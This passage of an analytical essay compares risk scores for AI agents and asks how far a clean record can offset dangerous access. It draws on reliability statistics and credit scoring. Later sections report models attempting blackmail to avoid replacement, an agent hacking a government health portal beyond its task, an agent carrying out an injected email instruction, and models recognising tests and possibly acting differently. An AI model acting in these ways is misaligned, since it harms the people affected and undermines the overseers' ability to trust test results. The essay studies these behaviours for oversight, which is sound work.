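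A clean record does not lower P's score under AIVSS, because the formula has no term for the agent's past behaviour. The closest term is the threat multiplier, which lowers the score when there are no known attacks. If the weakness in the changed-goal example were only theoretical, its score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7. The tool-misuse score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.7, because its CVSS score leaves little room for the agent's features to add to it.

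OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average scores and to treat those in the same band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 deserve the same priority. The warning is sensible, but it undermines the formula, because reducing a score by a third means little if distances on the scale have no fixed meaning. Reading scores by band also gives the mitigation factor more influence, because the bands hide most of the differences between the examples before mitigation. OWASP is developing decision trees to complement the score, which would avoid some of this arithmetic.

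### Misconduct that only adds

KYA, the trust layer that Quadri developed at Veldt Labs, treats good and bad conduct differently. Observed misconduct adds up to 50 points to an agent's risk, while a clean record adds nothing and subtracts nothing. If $A$ is the sum of points for the agent's configuration, $m_1, m_2, \dots$ are multipliers for dangerous combinations and $R$ is the points for misconduct, the total is

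$$S = \min\bigl(100,\; A \times \min(2,\, m_1 m_2 \cdots) + R\bigr)$$

In KYA, configuration alone can raise the score to 100, but capability adds at most 40 points to the weighted sum used for P, Q and R.

Suppose P works in production without oversight and has two tools, one that writes data and one reserved for administrators. It starts with 5 points and gets 30 for the lack of oversight, 15 for working in production, 12 for the two tools, 6 for write access and 20 for financial data. The total before any multipliers is 88, which is in the top band and requires explicit approval. A year of perfect conduct would not change this score. Having a human approve every action would remove 30 points and lower the total to 58.

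Evidence from attack tests and fairness audits is the only favorable input that lowers KYA's configuration score. An audit counts for half as much after 180 days, and missing audit evidence raises the score. KYA subtracts the audit credit before it applies its multipliers. The multiplier for an autonomous agent that writes data in production is 1.3, so P's sum would have to fall from 88 to 65, a credit of 23 points, before P left the top band. Quadri lists no cap on audit credit, so enough of it could in principle offset dangerous access.

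Quadri uses the multipliers because some features are worse together than separately. For example, an agent that can run code and also takes input from users gets a multiplier of 1.5, because an attacker may be able to run code through it. The product of the multipliers cannot exceed 2, and the software rejects any multiplier below 1. Quadri adds points for misconduct after the multiplication, so an attempt to use a forbidden tool adds the same number of points for an agent that can move money as for one that can only read reports, until the total reaches 100.

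The 50-point cap on misconduct also keeps some badly behaved agents out of the top risk band. A harmless read-only agent in Quadri's tests scores 34 for its configuration, so even the full 50 points for misconduct would bring it only to 84, one point below that band.

To see whether the multipliers affect decisions, Quadri scored six agent configurations with and without them.

| Configuration | Multiplier | Sum alone | With multiplier |
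|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous writer in production | 1.30 | 86, critical | 100, critical |
| Runs code from user input | 1.50 | 63, high | 94, critical |
| Self-hosted model with personal data | 1.20 | 64, high | 77, high |
| Untrusted agent that delegates widely | 1.20 | 57, medium | 68, high |
| Autonomous coding agent | 1.95 | 100, critical | 100, critical |
| Read-only agent with human approval | 1.00 | 34, medium | 34, medium |

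Two of the six moved to a higher band. As Quadri notes, the multipliers matter most in the middle of the scale, since the worst configurations are already in the top band. The test shows that multipliers can change a decision, but showing that the new decision is better would require evidence about which agents went on to cause harm.

Some of Quadri's worked examples also don't seem to match the published rules. One describes a bank's risk-review agent with factors of 6, 12, 20 and 30 points and a multiplier of 1.25. Without other adjustments, multiplying the sum of the factors by 1.25 gives 85, the start of the top band, but Quadri reports 77 and places the agent in the band below. An unlisted audit credit might explain the difference. Quadri also labels a medical agent with a score of 84 critical, although that band starts at 85.

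### Sums with an override

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, scores each request an agent makes instead of scoring the agent as a whole. The risk score of a request is

$$\min(100,\; B + F_{\text{res}} + F_{\text{ctx}} + F_{\text{hist}} + F_{\text{anom}})$$

$B$ depends on the type of action, with 0 for reading and 35 for a payment. $F_{\text{res}}$ adds 0 for a public resource, 15 for a sensitive one and 45 for a restricted one. The remaining terms cover context (such as a request outside working hours), the agent's history over the last 24 hours, and unusual patterns in its requests. At the standard level of autonomy, the system approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a human, and denies those that score 70 or more. These are the same cut-offs as for P, Q and R.

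A recent denial adds 20 points. With the context and anomaly terms at zero, this gives the following decisions.

| Request | Clean history | After a recent denial |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensitive file | 15, approved | 35, approved |
| Payment, public resource | 35, approved | 55, human review |
| Payment, sensitive resource | 50, human review | 70, denied |
| Payment, restricted resource | 80, denied | 100, denied |

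As in KYA, a bad history adds points, but a good one doesn't subtract any. If P pays from an account that counts as sensitive, a human has to review every payment, however many P has made without a problem. Scoring single requests is also more selective than scoring the whole agent, because P can still read files without review.

The override starts a cooldown after an agent receives three denials within ten minutes. During the cooldown, the system blocks all the agent's requests regardless of their scores, even a harmless read that scores 0. This stops an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but it can also block an agent that has done nothing wrong. If someone assigns P three payments from a restricted account, the system denies all three and then blocks P's routine work as well.

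*AgentAudit*, which came out of an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, calculates a trust score, where 100 is best, as a weighted sum of ten module scores. Whatever the weighted sum, the total cannot exceed 30 if any of three modules scores 29.9 or lower: security (resistance to attacks), tool faithfulness (whether the agent accurately reports what its tools returned) or execution integrity (whether it kept to the expected course of action).

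Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would score 92 without the cap and 30 with it. If the agent's security score rose from 29.9 to 30, its total would jump from 30 to 94.4.

The cap does not cover every serious failure. A low score for instruction integrity, which measures whether the user's instruction survives attempts to replace it, cannot trigger the cap, even though the component's weight of 0.15 is one of the two highest. An agent that scored 0 on instruction integrity and 100 on everything else would score 85 overall. In practice, a successful attempt to replace the instruction would probably lower the security score too, though not necessarily to 29.9.

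The security score is itself a weighted sum of results on six types of attack. Jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to get round the model's safety training, have a weight of 20%. An agent that gave in to every jailbreak but resisted all other attacks would score 80 for security and could have a total of 98.4. If each result were all or nothing, an agent would have to fail five of the six types before the cap applied. A veto on a component is therefore weak if the component is an average, because good results on other tests can offset a failure.

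The published test avoids this problem by giving each task at most one type of attack, but it then averages the task scores. The project ran five models once on each of nine tasks.

| Model | Mean trust score | Tasks at the cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 2 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | 0 |

Most of the gap between the top two models comes from the cap, which limited GPT-5's score on two tasks, a jailbreak and an email containing hidden instructions. On the other seven tasks, GPT-5 averaged 95.0, compared with 95.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. The cap prevents good results from hiding a failure within a task, but GPT-5's good results on other tasks still raised its mean to 80.6. For a veto to determine the final score, an operator has to apply it after all the averaging.

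On the email task, *AgentAudit* gave Claude Sonnet 5 a trust score of 91, even though its separate classification of how each agent behaved found that the model had understood the malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task but was classed as safe because it had failed to understand the instruction. The cap depends on the module scores, not on this classification. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the tests, including its own, and each task was run only once, so a single unusual result can move a model's mean by several points.

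None of the ten modules measures what the agent has access to. An agent with P's record would presumably score in the nineties whether it could empty a bank account or only read the balance. The cap cannot correct this, because an override can only be triggered by something the score includes.

### One high rating decides

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, take the opposite approach. Their framework, developed at the Responsible AI Institute, rates an agent as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and how easily someone can reverse its actions. It also records the agent's level of autonomy from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user can only watch. The conditions for the three tiers are:

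- Tier 1, low risk: every dimension is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2, medium risk: the highest dimension is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also lift borderline agents into this tier.
- Tier 3, high risk: any dimension is 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

Liu and colleagues say that the average helps to separate low from medium risk, but under these conditions it never changes the tier. If every dimension is 1, the average is exactly 1, so the requirement that it be below 1.5 is always met. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one dimension must be above 1, so the agent is already in Tier 2 or Tier 3. Apart from the autonomy level, the tier is simply the highest of the twelve ratings:

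$$\text{Tier} = \max(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_{12})$$

P has full authority to carry out transactions, which is rated 3 in ARC, so it belongs in Tier 3 whatever its other ratings are. ARC has no dimension for past behaviour, so nothing that P or Q does can raise its tier. If Q reads confidential internal documents and has no rating above 2, it stays in Tier 2 whether it breaks a rule in 60% of its tasks or in none.

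In their illustrative ratings of seven types of agent, Liu and colleagues put four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Decision-support systems average only 1.42, but a 3 for the sensitivity of their data puts them in Tier 3. The rule is meant to catch such cases, because the average would hide the fact that these systems may handle medical or financial records. But it also makes the tiers separate agents poorly. Tier 1 requires the lowest rating on all twelve dimensions, so an otherwise harmless agent is excluded if it remembers earlier messages in the same session.

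A worst-component rule also lets a single wrong rating change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, which their rubric rates as 3 for authority to act. But their illustration gives this type of agent a 1, the rating for agents that only read or advise, and places it in Tier 2. They add that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest suitable tier for any customer-facing transaction agent. A rating of 3 would have put it in Tier 3. If the ratings were summed instead, the same error would change the total by 2 points out of a possible 36.

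Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may be too restrictive and could discourage useful tools. They give the example of technology that listens to medical consultations, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that low risk elsewhere should not offset even one high-risk property, and that flagging such properties early will lead developers to build guardrails.

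Developers get little credit for doing so in the tier an agent receives. If P's developers required human approval for every payment, its autonomy rating could fall from 3 to 1, but its authority to act would keep it in Tier 3. This would be a bigger problem if Tier 3 meant a ban. Agents in this tier instead need controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval, so P could still work under close supervision.

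### Where the weights come from

None of the developers in the next table fitted the weights to records of harm.

| Score | Developer | Basis for the weights or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Agentic Risk Score | Hossain and colleagues | Argument about what drives attacks |
| AIVSS 0.8 | OWASP | Equal weights for the agent's features; consensus for the mitigation factor |
| KYA | Quadri | Governance literature, attack tests and expert judgement |
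| Agent Control Protocol | Fernandez | Example values |
| *AgentAudit* | Project at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Judgement about which failures spoil later steps |
| ARC | Liu and colleagues | No weights; dimensions drawn from existing governance frameworks |

Several published scores for AI agents leave their parameters open to revision. OWASP calls its mitigation factor of 0.67 provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Quadri describes calibration on data from deployed agents as the most consequential future work. *AgentAudit* lets users change its weights.

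Dawes's results suggest that rough weights can still rank agents reasonably well, but they do not support the cut-offs. OWASP took its severity bands from CVSS, although it warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. A strongly mitigated weakness cannot rate "High" because the provisional factor of 0.67 lowers even a score of 10 to 6.7, below the borrowed cut-off of 7.0. With a factor of 0.70, a score of 10 would fall only to 7.0 and still rate "High".

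KYA's customers may raise a risk weight or lower the score at which an agent counts as critical, but the software rejects changes that would make the rules more lenient. This prevents a customer from quietly weakening the controls on an agent like P. It also means that only the platform's administrators can reduce a default weight that is too high.

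## How much good behaviour can reduce the risk of dangerous access

An operator can also derive the trade-off between conduct and access from the harm that agents cause. The usual starting point is expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. If $p$ is the probability that a task ends in a costly failure and $L$ is the loss when it does, the expected harm per task is

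$$H = p\,L$$

P breaks a rule in 2 of every 100 tasks. Suppose one in 200 of those violations loses \$5 million. Q breaks a rule in 60 of every 100 tasks, and suppose one in 12 of those violations spoils a report that costs \$200 to redo.

| Agent | Costly failures | Loss per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 in 10,000 tasks | \$5,000,000 | \$500 |
| Q | 1 in 20 tasks | \$200 | \$10 |

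P fails 500 times less often than Q, but each of its failures costs 25,000 times as much, so P's expected harm is 50 times higher. Better conduct could close this gap. If P failed only once in 500,000 tasks, its expected harm would equal Q's, at \$10 per task.

Good behaviour therefore offsets access, but if the possible loss doubles, the failure rate has to halve to keep the risk the same. A one-point fall in non-compliance reduces the expected loss by \$250 a task for P and about 17 cents for Q, whereas under the additive rule it lowers both scores by 0.3 points.

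### Adding logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log_{10} H = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} L$$

For P this is −4 + 6.7 = 2.7, and for Q it is −1.3 + 2.3 = 1.0. Preferential independence therefore holds as long as neither factor is zero. If two agents could lose the same amount, the one that fails less often is safer, whatever that amount is.

A weighted sum of the raw values can still be badly wrong. Suppose an operator expresses the failure rate as a percentage and the loss as a percentage of \$5 million, then averages the two. An agent with P's access that fails once in 100 tasks scores 50.5 and has an expected harm of \$50,000. One that fails once in 10 million scores 50.0 and has an expected harm of 50 cents. Q scores 2.5, so it looks far safer than the second agent, although its expected harm is higher, at \$10.

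The operator could fix this by using logarithmic scales that add ten points for each tenfold increase in loss or in the failure rate. An equally weighted sum would then rank agents by expected harm, and a fixed number of points of conduct would offset a fixed number of points of access. On such a scale, reducing P's failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500,000 is worth 17 points. On the ordinary scale, if the same share of violations remained costly, non-compliance would fall from 2 to 0.04, which is worth 0.6 points after weighting.

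Taking logarithms doesn't help if access increases the harm from some failures and not others. One example is the operator who preferred a steady agent for read-only work and an obedient one for payments. If a violation causes harm $V$ and a lapse of attention causes harm $D$, the steady agent's expected harm is $0.3V + 0.1D$ and the obedient agent's is $0.1V + 0.4D$. The steady agent is safer when $V$ is less than $1.5D$, which is likely with read-only access and unlikely with access to a bank account. The operator's preferences are therefore the ones that minimise expected harm, but no sum of the separate components could represent them.

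### Refusing the trade at equal expected harm

If P does improve to one failure in 500,000 tasks and both agents perform 100,000 tasks a year, each will cost \$1 million a year on average. Q's cost comes from about 5,000 small failures a year, so it will almost always be within \$50,000 of the average. P will cost nothing in about 82% of years and at least \$5 million in the other 18%.

A firm that can budget \$1 million a year but would not survive a \$5 million loss should prefer Q, because P would have an 18% chance of closing the firm in any one year and a 63% chance over five years. Expected harm counts one loss of \$5 million as being as bad as 25,000 losses of \$200, which is reasonable only for someone who can absorb the large loss, as a big bank might. Money can't reverse a death or the publication of patients' records, so for harms like these an operator may reasonably set a limit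 on severity that applies however low the failure rate is.

Uncertainty about the failure rate is another reason for such a limit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. If P's operator applied the same minimum to tasks, P's expected harm could not fall below \$500, however good its record became. To lower it to \$10, the operator would have to reduce the possible loss to \$100,000.

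### What a clean record proves

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows how often P fails. In practice the operator has to infer this from P's record, and the best possible record has no costly failures at all. If each task fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

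$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

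After 10,000 clean tasks, P's operator can be 95% confident only that it fails no more than three times in 10,000, which allows an expected harm of up to \$1,500 a task. To show that the expected harm is no more than some target $H$, the operator needs

$$n = \frac{3L}{H}$$

clean tasks. Matching Q's \$10 takes 1.5 million, or just over four years at 1,000 tasks a day.

Even an agent that deserved to pass would usually fail this test. If P's true rate were one failure in 500,000 tasks, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 1.5 million without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 2.2 million. Testing on live payments would also be expensive, because an agent with a true rate of one failure in 10,000 tasks would lose an average of \$5 million in its first 10,000 tasks.

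Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The program therefore has an even chance of failing before it has doubled its failure-free running time. If the formula is applied to tasks, then after P has completed 10,000 without a failure, it has a 9% chance of failing in the next 1,000 and a 50% chance of failing in the next 10,000. Critical aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To claim from testing alone that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours, testers would have to run the software for a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 110,000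 years.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but most of the confidence then has to come from that knowledge. In another of their examples, an observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins. Developers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone, and instead combines tests, field data and near misses.

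Fixing failures as they appear helps less and less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Developers find and remove the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. An agent's developers can likewise remove its frequent small mistakes more easily than a rare one that empties an account.

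### Repeated tasks are weaker evidence

The rule of three treats every task as an independent trial. If P pays the same 200 suppliers each month, 1.5 million payments may contain only a few hundred different situations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that confidence based on assuming independence can be far too optimistic. It also finds that further clean tests can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence.

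This sounds paradoxical, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose an assessor starts with three possibilities:

- a 45% chance that the tasks are independent and P fails once in 500,000
- a 45% chance that the tasks are independent and P fails once in 10,000
- a 10% chance that the tasks are so alike that an agent which passes one will pass them all

After 50,000 clean tasks, the assessor can almost rule out the second possibility, and confidence in the first rises to 80%. After 1.5 million clean tasks, confidence in the first falls to 18%, because even an agent that fails only once in 500,000 tasks would probably have failed by then. A clean run that long would be expected if the tasks were nearly identical.

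*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies an exception for systems that might be completely free of faults. Clean tests cannot undermine confidence in such a system in this way, because a long clean run is no surprise. The paper's example is a reactor protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults. It would be hard to make that case for an agent built on a large language model, but easier for a short piece of code that rejects payments above a limit.

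*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success on one attempt overstates consistency in language models. The test groups 544 questions that people find easy into 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column below shows what that rate would be if every answer were an independent trial.

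| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The gap between the first and last models grows from 6.6 percentage points on one answer to 29.4 on sixteen. An operator who compares agents by average success rate would miss most of this difference.

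The models did better than independent trials would imply because their failures cluster. About half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Clustering makes a record more informative about tasks the agent has already done and less informative about new ones, even very similar ones. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three in only 11 of 324, so a test of just those three would have produced an almost clean record.

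The percentages themselves do not apply to payments. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and gave the models no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

### Greater access changes the tasks

Even a long and varied record shows only how an agent behaves in the job it has been doing. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could use test results from one environment to predict its reliability in another. Giving an agent more access usually means giving it different work too. If Q were promoted to P's job, its record of drafting reports would include no payments.

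A clean record can also fail to predict how an agent will behave in different circumstances. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed an executive's affair. None of the models misbehaved when the company had no plans to replace them and its goals did not conflict with theirs. When the company was both about to replace the model and pursuing conflicting goals, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

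Those scenarios were artificial because the researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless ways for the models to reach their goals. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, and a later post on its Alignment Science Blog refers to substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The experiment shows that conduct can change sharply with circumstances, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in real use.

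Attackers also add to the risk because they choose an agent's inputs instead of drawing them at random. An agent that mishandles one message in a million will probably have a clean record after 100,000 ordinary tasks, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every day. Dangerous access makes that message worth looking for, while few people would bother to attack an agent that drafts internal reports. If one in 10,000 of P's tasks came from an attacker and half of those attacks succeeded, the attacks alone would cost an average of \$250 a task, however many ordinary payments P had handled correctly.

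An agent can also gain access to more than its operator intended. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. The agent was doing a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). An operator who looked only at the assigned task would probably have placed this agent much closer to Q than to P.

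One incident doesn't give a failure rate without the number of similar tasks that went well, but it does show why a record may look cleaner than it should. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, so anyone checking public records that summer would have found nothing. If people notice and report only a fraction $d$ of failures, the upper bound becomes

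$$p \approx \frac{3}{d\,n}$$

If they notice half of them, P needs 3 million apparently clean tasks instead of 1.5 million.

### Models that recognise tests

Operators can test P in a simulation to avoid the consequences of live failures. The results may mislead, however, if the model detects that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behaves differently.

Recent models are good at recognising tests when asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

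*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could, when asked, tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The experiment did not measure whether models act on the difference.

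Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute for asking it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from UK AISI on two successive versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An operator who looked only at the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

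Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models could be used to tell tests from real conversations better than chance. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section symbol (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict from its internal activity which answers would have the symbol. None of the three families of methods they tried did consistently better than chance.

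In the same experiment, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice test, but in at most 0.2% of answers on two tests of agents' conduct. The result suggests that awareness of being tested depends a good deal on what the test looks like, but that model relied on conspicuous cues, so other models might recognise the agent tests more often.

How much awareness changes behaviour is less settled. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. The model attempted blackmail in about 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Zvi Mowshowitz repeats these figures in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. The difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since something else in the model's reasoning could have influenced both.

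A better test is to change the models' awareness of being tested directly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, altered the internal activity of several models as the models answered harmful requests. In one model, Qwen3, they could lower the rate of awareness from 13% to zero or raise it to 64%. Donnelly and colleagues report that such changes affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model. They also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects. An operator therefore has good reason to trust a simulated record less than a real one, but no established figure for how much less.

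More realistic tests can reduce the problem for ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that closely imitated a real coding assistant. On everyday tasks, the best model picked out the simulated transcript 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models still recognised as tests the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage, but they note that some recognition may be unavoidable in high-stakes scenarios because models rarely encounter such tasks in real use. P's operator has the same difficulty, since the most important failures are the hardest to simulate convincingly.

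### What long records and verified limits can show

Past behaviour can still help predict future behaviour. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed substantially, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional test of difficult prompts.

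This is good evidence that conduct in varied, realistic situations predicts conduct in similar ones. For P, however, even a fivefold error matters. If the operator expected one failure in 500,000 tasks and the true rate was one in 100,000, the expected harm would be \$50 a task instead of \$10. In the worst case for the newest model, the actual rate was 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. They do not offer their results as evidence about sudden expansions in what a model can do, and moving an agent from reports to payments would be such an expansion.

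An operator can raise an agent's access in small steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that aircraft certification can work this way. An aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, but a successful type goes on to make tens of millions of flights. Regulators first need enough confidence for six months with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports a larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars.

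By the rule of three, if the operator wants to be 95% confident that P's expected harm is no more than \$10 a task, P's access after $n$ clean tasks can put at most $10n/3$ dollars at risk. This limit grows by about \$3.33 with each clean task.

| Clean tasks | Highest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | \$5,000 |
| 15,000 | \$50,000 |
| 150,000 | \$500,000 |
| 1,500,000 | \$5,000,000 |

Under this rule, good behaviour increases the access an agent is allowed in proportion to its clean record, so a record ten times as long allows ten times the possible loss. The additive rule ignores the length of the record and treats P's non-compliance score of 2 the same whether it comes from 100 tasks or a million.

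The schedule relies on the failure rate staying the same as the limit rises. That is doubtful if higher limits attract attackers or bring new kinds of payment, so the operator should check for both at each step. Littlewood and Strigini warn that stepwise improvement is convincing only if the steps are small and their effects well understood, and that even a repair can introduce a new fault. Replacing the underlying model is a large change. The operator might still carry over part of the old record, but only with good evidence that the new model is no worse at the same job.

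Verified restrictions are often an easier way to gain confidence, because they reduce the loss without requiring the operator to measure a tiny failure rate. If a restriction capped P's loss at \$5,000, its expected harm at one failure in 10,000 tasks would be 50 cents, well below Q's \$10. P would need only 1,500 clean tasks to show it was no worse than Q, instead of 1.5 million. The operator can also test the restriction directly by trying to make payments that it should reject.

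The limit has to cover everything the agent could lose before someone steps in. If it applied only to single payments, P could still lose \$5 million by making 1,000 payments of \$5,000. The limit also has to work when the agent looks for another way to do its task, as the agent on the Medicare portal apparently did.

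## What lenders let borrowers offset

Lenders also have to decide how much a good record should count when a single failure could be expensive. They usually use a credit score to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and separate rules to determine how much the borrower can owe. Strengths can offset weaknesses freely in the score, but the rules allow much less of this.

### How a scorecard works

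A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for attributes such as having no recent missed payments, and adds them up. The points come from a logistic regression on past loans. If $p$ is the probability that a borrower defaults, which often means falling at least 90 days behind, the odds of repayment are $(1-p)/p$. The regression treats the logarithm of these odds as a weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

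Each $x_j$ is 1 if the borrower has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The analyst's software finds the coefficients $b_j$ that make the recorded repayments and defaults most probable.

To convert the result into points, the lender chooses how many points should double the odds. If 20 points double them and a score of 500 means even odds, then

$$\text{Score} = 500 + \frac{20}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

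A coefficient of 1 is then worth 20/ln 2, or about 29 points. The coefficients in this small scorecard are invented.

| Attribute | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for every applicant | 2.43 | 570 |
| No missed payment in the last two years | 1.04 | 30 |
| Uses less than 30% of existing credit | 0.69 | 20 |
| Oldest account open for more than five years | 0.35 | 10 |

Suppose one applicant has never missed a payment but uses most of her credit and opened her first account last year. Another missed a payment recently but uses little of his credit and has had an account for ten years. Both score 600, which corresponds to 32 to 1 odds of repayment, or a 3.0% probability of default.

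The scorecard is compensatory by design, like the additive rule for agents, but its points, unlike that rule's, correspond to changes in the odds of repayment. A missed payment divides those odds by about 2.8, and the other two attributes together multiply them by the same factor. If borrowers who score 600 start to default 6% of the time, the lender knows the scorecard is wrong.

### Weights from past defaults

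A scorecard may rest on millions of past loans, whereas none of the published agent scores examined earlier has weights fitted to records of harm. Operators could start collecting such records, but they would need a great many failures. If $d_1$ failures occur among cases with some attribute and $d_0$ among cases without it, and failures are rare, the standard error of the attribute's coefficient is roughly

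$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_1}+\frac{1}{d_0}}$$

A lender with 100,000 loans and a 3% default rate has 3,000 defaults. If half of them fall in each group, the lender can estimate the attribute's points to within about 2, with 95% confidence. An operator with 100,000 tasks and P's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only 10 failures. The margin of error is then about 36 points, more than any attribute in the example is worth. At \$5 million per failure, matching the lender's 3,000 defaults would cost \$15 billion.

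The operator could instead fit the weights to rule violations, since P would commit about 2,000 of them in 100,000 tasks. But only one in 200 of P's violations is costly, and the attributes that predict a typical violation may not predict a costly one.

Lenders lack some data too, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. An operator has even less data, since an agent like Q has no payment record.

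### Rules that points cannot override

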